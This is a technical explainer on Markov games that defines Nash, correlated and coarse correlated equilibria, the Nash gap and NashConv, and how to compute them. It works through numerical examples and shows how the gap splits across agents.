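# The Nash gap in multi-agent Markov games: measuring it, splitting it across agents, and learning policies that make it small

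## Markov games, policies and equilibria

A Markov game models several agents who act over time in a shared environment, each collecting its own rewards. At every step the agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the combined choice determines each agent's reward and the situation they face next. Economists have used the model for pricing and advertising, biologists for fisheries, and computer scientists for game-playing programs and teams of robots. Since an agent's best policy depends on what the others do, such a game usually has no single best policy, so researchers look for an equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by departing alone. Learning algorithms rarely reach an equilibrium exactly, and the Nash gap measures how far they fall short. It is the most that any one agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

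### The model

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the version of a Markov game that most of the learning theory uses. The game has $m$ agents and $S$ possible states, and agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$, every agent observes the current state $s_h$ and picks an action without seeing the others' choices, which gives the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$. Agent $i$ receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s_h, \mathbf{a})$ between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s_h, \mathbf{a})$. The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends on the current state and joint action and not on anything earlier. If rewards or transition probabilities differ from step to step, the game is non-stationary.

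The number of joint actions in a state is the product $\prod_i A_i$. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, and the model has a separate row of transition probabilities for each joint action in every state at every step.

A joint policy $\pi$ is a rule for how all the agents act. The value function of agent $i$ gives the total reward that the agent can expect from step $h$ onwards, starting in state $s$, if everyone follows $\pi$:

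$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_{i,h}(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h) + r_{i,h+1}(s_{h+1}, \mathbf{a}_{h+1}) + \dots + r_{i,H}(s_H, \mathbf{a}_H) \;\big|\; s_h = s \,\big].$$

Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the value of an episode lies between 0 and $H$. Anyone who knows the game can compute these values backwards from the last step, where the value is the expected reward. At each earlier step, the value is the expected reward at that step plus the expected value of the next state.

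The definition allows any relation among the agents' rewards, and the term "general-sum" covers all of these cases. The game is purely cooperative if all agents have the same rewards. A two-player game is zero-sum if $r_{2,h} = -r_{1,h}$, so that one player's gain is the other's loss.

Many papers use a discounted version with no final step. The rewards and transitions do not change over time, and a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, replaces $H$, and no value exceeds it. Some papers, such as Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, also multiply every value by $1-\gamma$, which puts it back on the scale of a single step's reward. A gap of 0.1 is large on that scale but trivial when values run up to 100, so readers need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret the gap it reports.

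### From Shapley to Littman

Lloyd Shapley defined the model in 1953 under the name "stochastic games". Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley studied two players with opposed interests and assumed that the game had some chance of stopping at every step, whatever the players did (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Play therefore eventually ends, and the expected payoffs are finite. He proved that such a game has a value, meaning an amount that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent from being exceeded, and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. The chance of stopping is equivalent to discounting, because if the game continues after each step with probability $\gamma$, play reaches a reward $t$ steps ahead with probability $\gamma^t$. *On the complexity of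 computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* describes how Fink later proved that an equilibrium in such state-dependent strategies exists for any number of players with arbitrary rewards.

Reinforcement learning researchers, who study agents that learn from trial and reward, adopted Markov games four decades after Shapley introduced them. Their standard model was the Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Markov game with one agent. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Michael Littman argued that an MDP can represent other agents only as a fixed part of the environment, and he proposed using two-player zero-sum Markov games instead. He presented Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he described MDPs as a specialisation of Markov games, since Shapley's results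 came four years before MDPs were defined, and he wished he had kept the older name, stochastic games.

### Product and correlated policies

Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, but a Markov game may have no deterministic equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who expects it, and the only policy that no opponent can exploit plays each option with probability one third. When several agents randomise, it matters whether they do so independently or jointly.

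In a product policy the agents randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. A correlated policy can assign any probabilities to the joint actions. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes both types using a random sample $\omega$ that is drawn before the episode starts. Each agent chooses its actions based on $\omega$ and the history of play. Under a correlated policy, all agents use the same $\omega$. Under a product policy, $\omega$ consists of independent parts $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$, and agent $i$ uses only $\omega_i$.

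The agents therefore need a common signal to carry out a correlated policy. They do not need to communicate during play, because an operator could load the same random seed into each agent beforehand. The signal can also link an agent's choices at different steps, because $\omega$ stays the same throughout the episode. A policy is Markov if the choice at each step depends only on the current state and step, with fresh randomness each time.

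### Best responses

Suppose that all agents except $i$ follow fixed Markov policies, written $\pi_{-i}$. Agent $i$ does not know which actions the others will take next, but it can average over them. If it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ at step $h$, its expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are

$$\bar r_{h}(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r_{i,h}(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big], \qquad \bar P_h(s'\mid s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P_h(s'\mid s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big].$$

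The other agents have vanished into the averages. What remains has states, one agent's actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and so it is an ordinary MDP. A best response is an optimal policy of that MDP, and backward recursion finds it, with the value set to zero after step $H$:

$$V_{i,h}^{\star,\pi_{-i}}(s) = \max_{a_i}\Big\{\bar r_h(s,a_i) + \sum_{s'} \bar P_h(s'\mid s,a_i)\, V_{i,h+1}^{\star,\pi_{-i}}(s')\Big\}.$$

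The maximum exists because the agent has finitely many actions. The best response can be deterministic because a randomised choice earns a weighted average of the numbers in braces, which never exceeds the largest of them. Neyman proves the counterpart for discounted games, where some deterministic policy that does not depend on the step number is optimal from every starting state.

The argument holds only if the other agents play Markov policies. If they follow a shared signal or react to the past, agent $i$ can learn something about their later actions from their earlier ones, so the current state no longer contains everything relevant. Treating the whole history as the state solves this. A deterministic best response still exists, but it may depend on all of that history, and the problem becomes much larger.

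Littman used this construction to test policies for a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained some with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates the long-run worth of each action in each state, and others with minimax-Q, his variant for zero-sum games. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger against it with Q-learning, which is sound here because a frozen opponent leaves an MDP. One Q-learning policy had won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-written one, but it won none against its challenger. The two minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% against theirs, where an optimal policy would have broken even.

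### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy $\pi$ under which every agent already plays a best response. For each agent $i$, the value $V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s)$ that it gets from a starting state $s$ then equals its best-response value $V_{i,1}^{\star,\pi_{-i}}(s)$.

Chen and colleagues ask for this at every starting state, while Jin and colleagues fix one starting state and ask for it only there.

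Equilibrium needs a more careful definition for a correlated policy, because the policy's signal gives each agent information about the others. The signal amounts to a private recommendation of one action to each agent at each step. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), no agent gains by ignoring its recommendations and playing a policy chosen in advance, so $V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s) \ge V_{i,1}^{\star,\pi_{-i}}(s)$. In a correlated equilibrium (CE), no agent gains even if it sees each recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. Jin and colleagues formalize this with a strategy modification $\phi_i$, a rule that takes the history and the recommended action and returns the action to play instead. The policy is a CE if no such rule raises any agent's value.

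For single-step games, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) defines both CE and CCE using a table $\phi(a,b)$, the probability that the agent plays $b$ when the recommendation is $a$. A distribution over joint actions is a CE if no such table raises an agent's expected payoff. For a CCE, this only has to hold for tables whose rows are all the same, because an agent that decides in advance cannot react to $a$.

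The following one-step game has all three kinds of equilibrium. Two players each pick A, B or C. Each cell lists the row player's reward, then the column player's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, −1 |
| C | −1, 2 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The players want to match on A or on B, and C is a poor choice whatever the other player does. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to play A, or for both to play B. In a third Nash equilibrium, each player tosses a private coin to choose between A and B, so they match only half the time and earn 1 each on average.

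If the two players share one coin flip and both play A on heads and B on tails, each earns 2. A player told to play A knows that the other will also play A, so switching would lower its payoff by at least 2. The shared coin is therefore a correlated equilibrium (CE). It is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires the players to randomize independently, because independent choices between A and B would sometimes produce a mismatch.

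Finally, suppose a shared die picks one of the pairs (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C), each with probability one third. The players earn $(2+2+1)/3 = 5/3$ on average. A player who ignores the die and always plays A, while the other follows it, meets A, B and C equally often and earns $(2+0+2)/3 = 4/3$. Always playing B also earns $4/3$, and always playing C earns $-1/3$. Committing to any fixed action before the roll is therefore strictly worse than following the die, so this distribution is a CCE. The loss comes from giving up coordination, which is why the definition of a CCE has an inequality where that of a Nash equilibrium has an equality. The distribution is not a CE, because a player who sees C can switch to A and earn 2 instead of 1.

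In every Markov game, every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium (CE), and every CE is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). A Nash equilibrium is a CE because, under a product policy, an agent's recommendation carries no information about the other agents' random choices, so modifying it gains the agent no more than an ordinary best response would. A CE is a CCE because a strategy modification may ignore the recommendations and play a best response, so if no modification improves an agent's return, no deviation chosen in advance does either.

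In one-step games, CE and CCE can differ only if some player has at least three actions. With two actions, "always play B" changes a player's action only when the recommendation was A, so it is the same deviation as "play B when told A"; *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) notes that the two sets coincide in such games. With more actions, the difference can be large. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) gives a family of games in which the players' total reward in the best CE is always 1, while the total in the best CCE grows without limit along the family. The CCE guarantee is weaker, however, because players must commit to following the signal before they see it.

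In a one-step game, the set of CEs and the set of CCEs are both convex (*A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games*, 2013), so a lottery between two members of either set is also in that set. Nash equilibria lack this property. For example, the shared coin above is a lottery between two Nash equilibria but is not one itself. The difference matters for computation, because standard optimisation methods find a CCE efficiently, while Nash equilibria are in general intractable to compute outside special cases such as two-player zero-sum games.

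### Where the data come from and how to count them

An algorithm that learns a policy usually does not know the transition probabilities and must learn from data. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting that data. With a generative model, or simulator, the learner picks any state, joint action and step and receives a random next state from the corresponding distribution, as many times as it likes. In the online setting, the learner can only play episodes from the start of the game, so to learn about a remote state it must first find a way to reach it. In the offline setting, it has a fixed dataset, typically a log of some earlier policy's play, and cannot collect more. If the log contains no examples of an agent deviating in a certain way, the learner cannot work out what that deviation would lead to, however much computation it uses.

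The sample complexity of a method is the amount of data it needs to bring the error below a chosen $\varepsilon$ with high probability. Authors state it in the notation $\widetilde O(\cdot)$. Plain $O(g)$ means "at most a constant times $g$", with the same constant for every game, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are missing too. An analysis of a simple simulator method in Chen and colleagues shows what disappears. The method draws $N$ samples for every combination of state, joint action and step, and it suffices to take

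$$N \ge \frac{C H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{SHN\prod_i A_i}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $C$ an unspecified constant. There are $SH\prod_i A_i$ combinations, so the total is $\widetilde O(H^4 S \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2)$. The formula tells a reader that halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times the data and doubling the horizon sixteen times. It does not give a number of samples that anyone could budget for. The missing logarithm is not always negligible either: it contains the product of the action counts, and so it grows in proportion to the number of agents.

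Bounds also differ in whether they count episodes or transitions, which are single observed moves from one state to the next and are often called samples. One episode supplies $H$ transitions, so a bound in transitions has one more factor of $H$ than the same bound in episodes. For two-player zero-sum games, *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) reports that V-learning, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, needs $\widetilde O(H^5 S(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, or $\widetilde O(H^6 S(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2)$ transitions. Li and colleagues' own method needs $\widetilde O(H^4 S(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2)$ transitions from a simulator.

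V-learning's $H^5$ bound is in episodes, while the simulator method's $H^4$ bound is in transitions. Each episode has $H$ transitions, so the two methods differ by a factor of $H^2$. With $H = 10$, $S = 100$, five actions for each player and $\varepsilon = 1$, a tenth of the largest possible value, the simulator method needs $10^7$ transitions, leaving out constants and logarithms. V-learning needs $10^8$ episodes, which is $10^9$ transitions. Even in the same units, the data differ, because an episode's transitions lie along a single path of play, whereas a simulator's can come from wherever the learner chooses.

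Bounds can gain another factor of $H$ when transition probabilities change between steps. For discounted games with fixed transition probabilities, Li and colleagues quote a bound of $\widetilde O(H^3 S A_1 A_2/\varepsilon^2)$ transitions sampled from a simulator, where $H$ is the effective horizon. The corresponding bound for non-stationary games with $H$ steps has $H^4$ because each step has its own transition probabilities.

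## Defining the Nash gap and computing it for a known game

The $\varepsilon$ in a sample-complexity bound is a limit on some measure of error. When the goal is an equilibrium, the measure starts from the deviation gain of each agent, which is the agent's best-response value minus its value under the joint policy:

$$g_i(\pi) = V_{i,1}^{\star,\pi_{-i}}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1).$$

If $g_i = 0.1$, agent $i$ could raise its expected total reward by 0.1 by switching policy, provided that nobody else reacts. There are two common ways to turn the $m$ gains into a single number. The Nash gap takes the largest and NashConv takes the sum:

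$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i g_i(\pi), \qquad \mathrm{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^m g_i(\pi).$$

Under a product policy no gain is negative, because an agent can always keep the policy it has. Each measure is therefore zero exactly when no agent can gain, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. It also follows that

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathrm{NashConv}(\pi) \;\le\; m \cdot \mathrm{NashGap}(\pi).$$

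The left side is an equality if only one agent can gain, and the right side if all agents can gain equally.

Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, use the maximum, which they call the NE-gap, and define an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium as a product policy whose NE-gap is at most $\varepsilon$. A policy with NashConv below $\varepsilon$ always meets this definition, but with ten agents, a policy with a Nash gap of 0.1 can have a NashConv of up to 1. To turn a method's guarantee on the Nash gap into the same guarantee on NashConv, one has to run it at $\varepsilon/m$, where $m$ is the number of agents. Since the data requirement of most methods grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, this takes $m^2$ times the data. The increase is a factor of four for two agents, which $\widetilde O$ notation omits, and a factor of 100 for ten.

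Song and colleagues use the same maximum to define an approximate CCE for correlated policies, under which a gain can be negative. In the earlier example of a shared die, each player's gain is $4/3 - 5/3 = -1/3$, so the Nash gap is $-1/3$, NashConv is $-2/3$, and the inequalities above fail. The maximum is the safer measure for correlated policies because, in a sum, one agent's negative gain can cancel another's positive gain.

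In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv simplifies. Write $V$ for player 1's value and let $\dagger$ mark a player who best-responds. Player 1's gain is $V^{\dagger,\pi_2} - V^{\pi}$. Player 2 wants $V$ to be small, so its gain is $V^{\pi} - V^{\pi_1,\dagger}$. When the two are added, the value of the policy itself cancels:

$$g_1 + g_2 = V^{\dagger,\pi_2}(s_1) - V^{\pi_1,\dagger}(s_1).$$

This difference is the duality gap. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game as a pair of policies whose duality gap is at most $\varepsilon$. This definition can be up to twice as strict as that of Song and colleagues.

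### Where the measure comes from

The sum of gains is nearly as old as the Markov game. Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, introduced a function of two joint policies, $x$ and $y$, for games in which each agent makes one choice. With $u_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff, it is

$$\Psi(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^m \big[\,u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\,\big].$$

Each term is the amount agent $i$ gains by moving from $x_i$ to $y_i$ while the other agents stay at $x$. For fixed $x$, we can maximise $\Psi$ over $y$ one agent at a time, because $y_i$ appears only in the $i$-th term. The maximum is $\sum_i g_i(x)$, or NashConv.

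Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, search for an equilibrium by minimising this maximum, which reaches its minimum of zero at an equilibrium. The maximum has kinks wherever an agent's best response switches from one action to another, and these cause problems for gradient methods. Marrinan and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert x-y\rVert^2$, inside the maximisation, which smooths the function without moving its zeros. They assume that each player's cost is convex in that player's own decision, but the method is still guaranteed only to find a stationary point, which is an equilibrium under a further condition.

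Markov games usually violate the convexity assumption because an agent's value contains products of its own probabilities, such as the probability of entering a state times the probability of an action there. Qin and Etesami (2023), in *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games*, avoid this problem for games in which each player has a private state that only its own actions affect, as when households in an energy market each manage a battery and interact only through the price. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the long-run share of time that the player spends in each state taking each action, because a player's payoff is linear in its own occupancy measure. With no assumption on the rewards, their learning algorithm makes an averaged version of the Nikaidô–Isoda gap small in a polynomial number of episodes. They describe this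 result as weaker than convergence to an equilibrium policy.

Poker researchers arrived at the same quantity by asking how much a perfect opponent could win from a program, which they called exploitability. Suppose the opponent knows the program's policy and the two swap seats after every hand. The opponent wins $V^{\dagger,\pi_2}$ on average in the first seat and $-V^{\pi_1,\dagger}$ in the second. Its average winnings per hand are half the duality gap, which is why some authors and game software divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability.

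In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) wrote the measure as a sum over any number of players, called it NashConv, and described it as common in poker research. They reserved "exploitability" for the two-player case and did not divide by two. They tested the measure on Leduc poker, a benchmark with six cards and two betting rounds. Their methods build a collection of policies by repeatedly training a new one against a mixture of the old ones. Early in training, these methods lowered NashConv faster than neural fictitious self-play, an established alternative, but they ended with a higher value. Against a fixed set of opponents, the new methods won more than neural fictitious self-play did. A small NashConv limits how much a worst-case opponent can gain, but a player can achieve it without being especially good at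 beating weak opponents.

*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) defines exploitability for any number of players as the sum of each player's best gain from deviating alone, not divided by the number of players, and notes that this sum is the maximum of the Nikaidô–Isoda function. Its definition of an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, however, uses the largest gain of any one player.

### Computing the gap from a model

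If the rewards, the transition probabilities and every agent's policy are known, and the policies are Markov, anyone can compute the gap exactly.

1. Evaluate the joint policy. Starting from zero after step $H$ and working backwards, compute for every agent, step and state
$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{\mathbf a} \pi_h(\mathbf a \mid s)\Big[ r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$
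2. Pick an agent $i$, freeze the others, and average over their actions to get the single-agent problem with $\bar r_h(s,a_i)$ and $\bar P_h(s' \mid s,a_i)$ from the previous section.
3. Run backward induction on that problem, taking the best action of agent $i$ in every state. The value at the start is $V_{i,1}^{\star,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)$.
4. Subtract $V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1)$ to get $g_i$. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other agents, then take the largest gain or the sum.

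In a zero-sum game, step 1 is unnecessary if only the duality gap is needed, because the value of the policy cancels. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, computes best-response values in a slightly different order, first finding the value of every joint action and then averaging over the frozen player's choice. This gives the same answer.

The average over the other agents' moves has to come before the maximum over the agent's own actions. Reversing the order lets the agent pick a different best action for each move of the others, as if it could see their moves before choosing its own. Becker and Sunberg (2025) similarly note in *Simultaneous AlphaZero* that modelling a simultaneous game as turn-based gives results that are too optimistic for whoever moves last.

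The averaging takes most of the computation. It runs over every agent, step, state, joint action and next state, so it takes on the order of $m H S^2 \prod_j A_j$ multiplications, while the backward induction needs only about $H S^2 A_i$ for agent $i$. With two players, five actions each, 100 states and ten steps, the total is about five million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. With ten agents, ten actions each, and the same number of states and steps, it is $10^{16}$. Storage is a worse obstacle, since the table of transition probabilities has $10^{15}$ entries, or eight petabytes at eight bytes each. The number of multiplications falls if each joint action can lead to only a few next states, say $K$, because $S^2$ becomes $SK$, but it still grows with the product of the action counts.

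Checking a policy is much easier than finding a good one. The check solves $m$ single-agent problems, and the computation required is proportional to the size of the game's tables, up to a factor of $m$. Song and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard even if the game is fully known, so researchers expect that no efficient algorithm exists.

Liu and colleagues point out that their algorithm returns a single Markov policy, while some competing methods return a nested mixture of Markov policies that is awkward to store and execute. Such a mixture is also awkward to check, because the best response to it may depend on the whole history. The small game above, with 100 states and 25 joint actions, has about $4 \times 10^{32}$ possible histories at the tenth step.

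The computation needs the complete model. Averaging the rewards in recordings of the joint policy estimates $V_{i,1}^{\pi}$, but the best-response value also depends on deviations that never appear in the recordings. When no model is available, or the tables are too large, researchers train an approximate best response instead, and its gain is a lower bound on the true gain.

### A worked example: stop or go

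Player 1 first chooses to stop or go. Stopping ends the game with payoffs of 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2. If player 1 chooses to go, both players pick heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 gets 1 if the picks match, and player 2 gets 1 if they don't. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant, which doesn't affect how much a player can gain by deviating.

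In the example joint policy, player 1 goes with probability 0.5 and, in the guessing state, plays heads with probability 0.7. Player 2 plays heads with probability 0.8.

The evaluation starts in the guessing state. The players match with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, so the state is worth 0.62 to player 1 and 0.38 to player 2. One step earlier the values are

$$V_1^{\pi} = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.62 = 0.61, \qquad V_2^{\pi} = 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.38 = 0.39.$$

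Now hold player 2's policy fixed. In the guessing state, heads gives player 1 an expected 0.8 and tails 0.2, so the best response plays heads and the state is worth 0.8. Going is therefore better than stopping, which gives 0.6, so the best-response value is 0.80 and player 1's gain is $0.80 - 0.61 = 0.19$. Backward induction is essential here because each change is worth more when player 1 also makes the other. If player 1 always went but kept its old mix of heads and tails, it would earn only 0.62.

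If player 1's policy is fixed, player 2's best response is to play tails, which mismatches with probability 0.7. Player 2 cannot affect whether player 1 goes, so its best-response value is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.55$, and its gain is $0.55 - 0.39 = 0.16$.

The Nash gap is 0.19 and NashConv is 0.35. When player 2 best-responds, player 1 gets $1 - 0.55 = 0.45$, so the duality gap is $0.80 - 0.45 = 0.35$, which matches NashConv. Liu and colleagues split the duality gap into one shortfall for each player by subtracting and adding the value of the game.

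NashConv adds up what each player would gain by switching strategy alone. Marrinan and colleagues warn against reading it as the amount by which total payoffs would rise if everyone improved at once. In the example, if both players switch to their best responses together, player 1 plays heads and player 2 plays tails. They never match, so player 1's payoff falls from 0.61 to 0 and player 2's rises from 0.39 to 1, leaving the total at 1.

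Taking the maximum before the average would also give a wrong answer, because that amounts to letting player 1 see player 2's choice. Player 1 would then match every time and earn 1, and the computed gain would be 0.39, about twice the true one.

In one equilibrium of this game, player 1 always stops and both players toss a fair coin in the guessing state. Player 1 would earn only 0.5 by going, and player 2 cannot change its own payoff, so both gains are zero.

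### One policy, several scores

The policy in the example has a Nash gap of 0.19, a NashConv of 0.35, and an exploitability of 0.175 if exploitability is defined as NashConv divided by the number of players. All three values are correct, but papers use the same names for different quantities. Becker and Sunberg use "Nash gap" for the sum of the players' gains (NashConv), although their $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium limits each player's gain separately. In their terms, this policy is a 0.19-Nash equilibrium with a Nash gap of 0.35. By the definition of Liu and colleagues, it is only a 0.35-Nash equilibrium.

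The starting state is another source of differences. Song and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measure the gains from one fixed state. *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* (2023) uses "Nash gap" for the duality gap at the worst state, while *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) averages the duality gap over a distribution of starting states. In the guessing state, player 1 can gain $0.80 - 0.62 = 0.18$ and player 2 can gain $0.70 - 0.38 = 0.32$. If the game may start there as well, the same policy has these scores:

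| Measure | From the first state | At the worst state | Average of the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Sum of gains | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Sum divided by two | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.2125 |

The 0.24 is the larger of the two players' average gains. Taking the larger gain in each state and then averaging would give 0.255. If the two players' gains were summed instead, the order would not matter.

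Measuring the Nash gap from a fixed start state can hide bad play in states that the policy never reaches. Suppose player 1 always stops but would always play heads if it ever reached the guessing state, where player 2 tosses a fair coin. From the first state, neither player can gain by changing its policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. From the guessing state, player 2 could gain 0.5 by always playing tails. The worst-state gap is the relevant measure if a fault or an unexpected opponent can put the agents in a state that they never visit by choice.

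Two papers may both report "exploitability" when only one of them divides the sum by two. If that paper reports 0.175 for this policy and the other reports 0.30 for a better one, a reader who compares the numbers directly will pick the worse policy. Doubling the 0.175 fixes the comparison. No such conversion exists between the sum and the maximum, because they can rank policies differently. Suppose player 1 always stops and player 2 plays heads with probability 0.85. Player 1 could now earn 0.85 by going and playing heads, a gain of 0.25, and player 2 can gain nothing. This second policy is better than the original by NashConv (0.25 against 0.35) but worse by Nash gap (0.25 against 0.19).

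## How the gap splits across agents, states and sources of error

A Nash gap of 0.19 means that an agent could do better, but it does not show which policy to change, which states cause the gap, or whether more data would help. Researchers answer such questions by writing the gap as a sum of smaller parts. They can often divide the same gap in more than one way, and different divisions can attribute it to different agents, states or sources of error.

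### Gains agent by agent

The deviation gains $g_1, \dots, g_m$ split the gap by agent, and the remaining choice is between their sum (NashConv) and their maximum (the Nash gap).

The maximum suits questions about stability. Suppose that each of 100 agents could gain 0.01 by deviating, and that retraining would lower an agent's reward by the equivalent of 0.05. The Nash gap is 0.01, so no agent would benefit from leaving the joint policy. We couldn't tell this from the NashConv of 1 alone, because a single agent might account for all of it.

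The sum suits tracking progress during training because the maximum doesn't fall until the worst agent improves. If ten agents each start with a gain of 0.5 and nine of them get down to 0.1, NashConv falls from 5 to 1.4, but the Nash gap stays at 0.5.

The order of averaging and taking the maximum also matters when the policies change during training. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) defines the Nash regret as the largest gain at each training iteration, averaged over all iterations. If the Nash regret is at most $\varepsilon$, at least one of the joint policies seen in training is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Averaging each agent's gain first and then taking the largest average gives no such guarantee. Suppose the gains of two agents alternate between $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.2)$. Each agent's average gain is 0.1, but every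 joint policy has a Nash gap of 0.2, so the Nash regret is 0.2.

A small Nash regret does not show which iteration has a small gap, and it need not be the last one, because the gap can rise again during training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for proving a guarantee for the average over iterations in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*.

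### The player who can gain and the policy at fault

An agent can have a large gain because another agent's policy is flawed, even if its own policy is good. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Player 1 chooses uniformly at random and player 2 always plays rock, so both earn 0 on average. Player 1 could switch to paper and win every round, so its gain is 1. Player 2 gains nothing by switching, because every choice earns 0 on average against uniform play. All of the gain therefore belongs to player 1, although player 1 already has the equilibrium policy and the flaw is in player 2's.

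Acting on the gains would widen the gap here. If a trainer moves player 1 to always playing paper, player 2 can go from losing every round to winning every round by switching to scissors. That is a gain of 2, so NashConv doubles from 1 to 2. Moving player 2 to uniform play instead would reduce it to zero.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the value of the game, $V^\star$, makes it possible to judge each policy separately. It is what player 1 earns when both play an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues split the duality gap around it:

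$$V^{\dagger,\pi_2} - V^{\pi_1,\dagger} = \big(V^{\dagger,\pi_2} - V^\star\big) + \big(V^\star - V^{\pi_1,\dagger}\big).$$

The term $V^\star - V^{\pi_1,\dagger}$ is the exploitability of player 1's policy, the amount by which its guaranteed value falls short of the value of the game. Likewise, $V^{\dagger,\pi_2} - V^\star$ is the exploitability of player 2's policy. Both terms are nonnegative, and each depends only on the policy of the player it describes.

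In the stop-or-go example, where player 1 can stop for 0.6 or go on to a guessing game, the value of the game is 0.6. Player 2's policy lets a best-responding opponent earn 0.80, so its exploitability is 0.20. Player 1's policy guarantees only 0.45, so its exploitability is 0.15.

| | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain | Exploitability of player 1's policy | Exploitability of player 2's policy | Sum either way |
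|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or go | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Uniform against always rock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A little algebra connects the columns:

$$g_1 = \big(V^{\dagger,\pi_2} - V^\star\big) - \big(V^{\pi} - V^\star\big), \qquad g_2 = \big(V^\star - V^{\pi_1,\dagger}\big) + \big(V^{\pi} - V^\star\big).$$

Player 1's gain is therefore the exploitability of player 2's policy, minus the amount player 1 already earns above the value of the game. In the example, player 2's policy has exploitability 0.20 and player 1 earns 0.61, which is 0.01 above the value, so player 1's gain is $0.20 - 0.01 = 0.19$. When the players' current earnings are close to the value of the game, each player's gain mostly measures the other player's mistakes.

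Policy exploitability is the right measure for someone who will use one policy against unknown opponents, as with a poker program. Each player's gain from deviating is more useful if the two policies will keep playing each other and we want to know whether either player has a reason to change. A small Nash gap also limits exploitability. If neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$, the two exploitabilities sum to at most $2\varepsilon$, so neither exceeds $2\varepsilon$.

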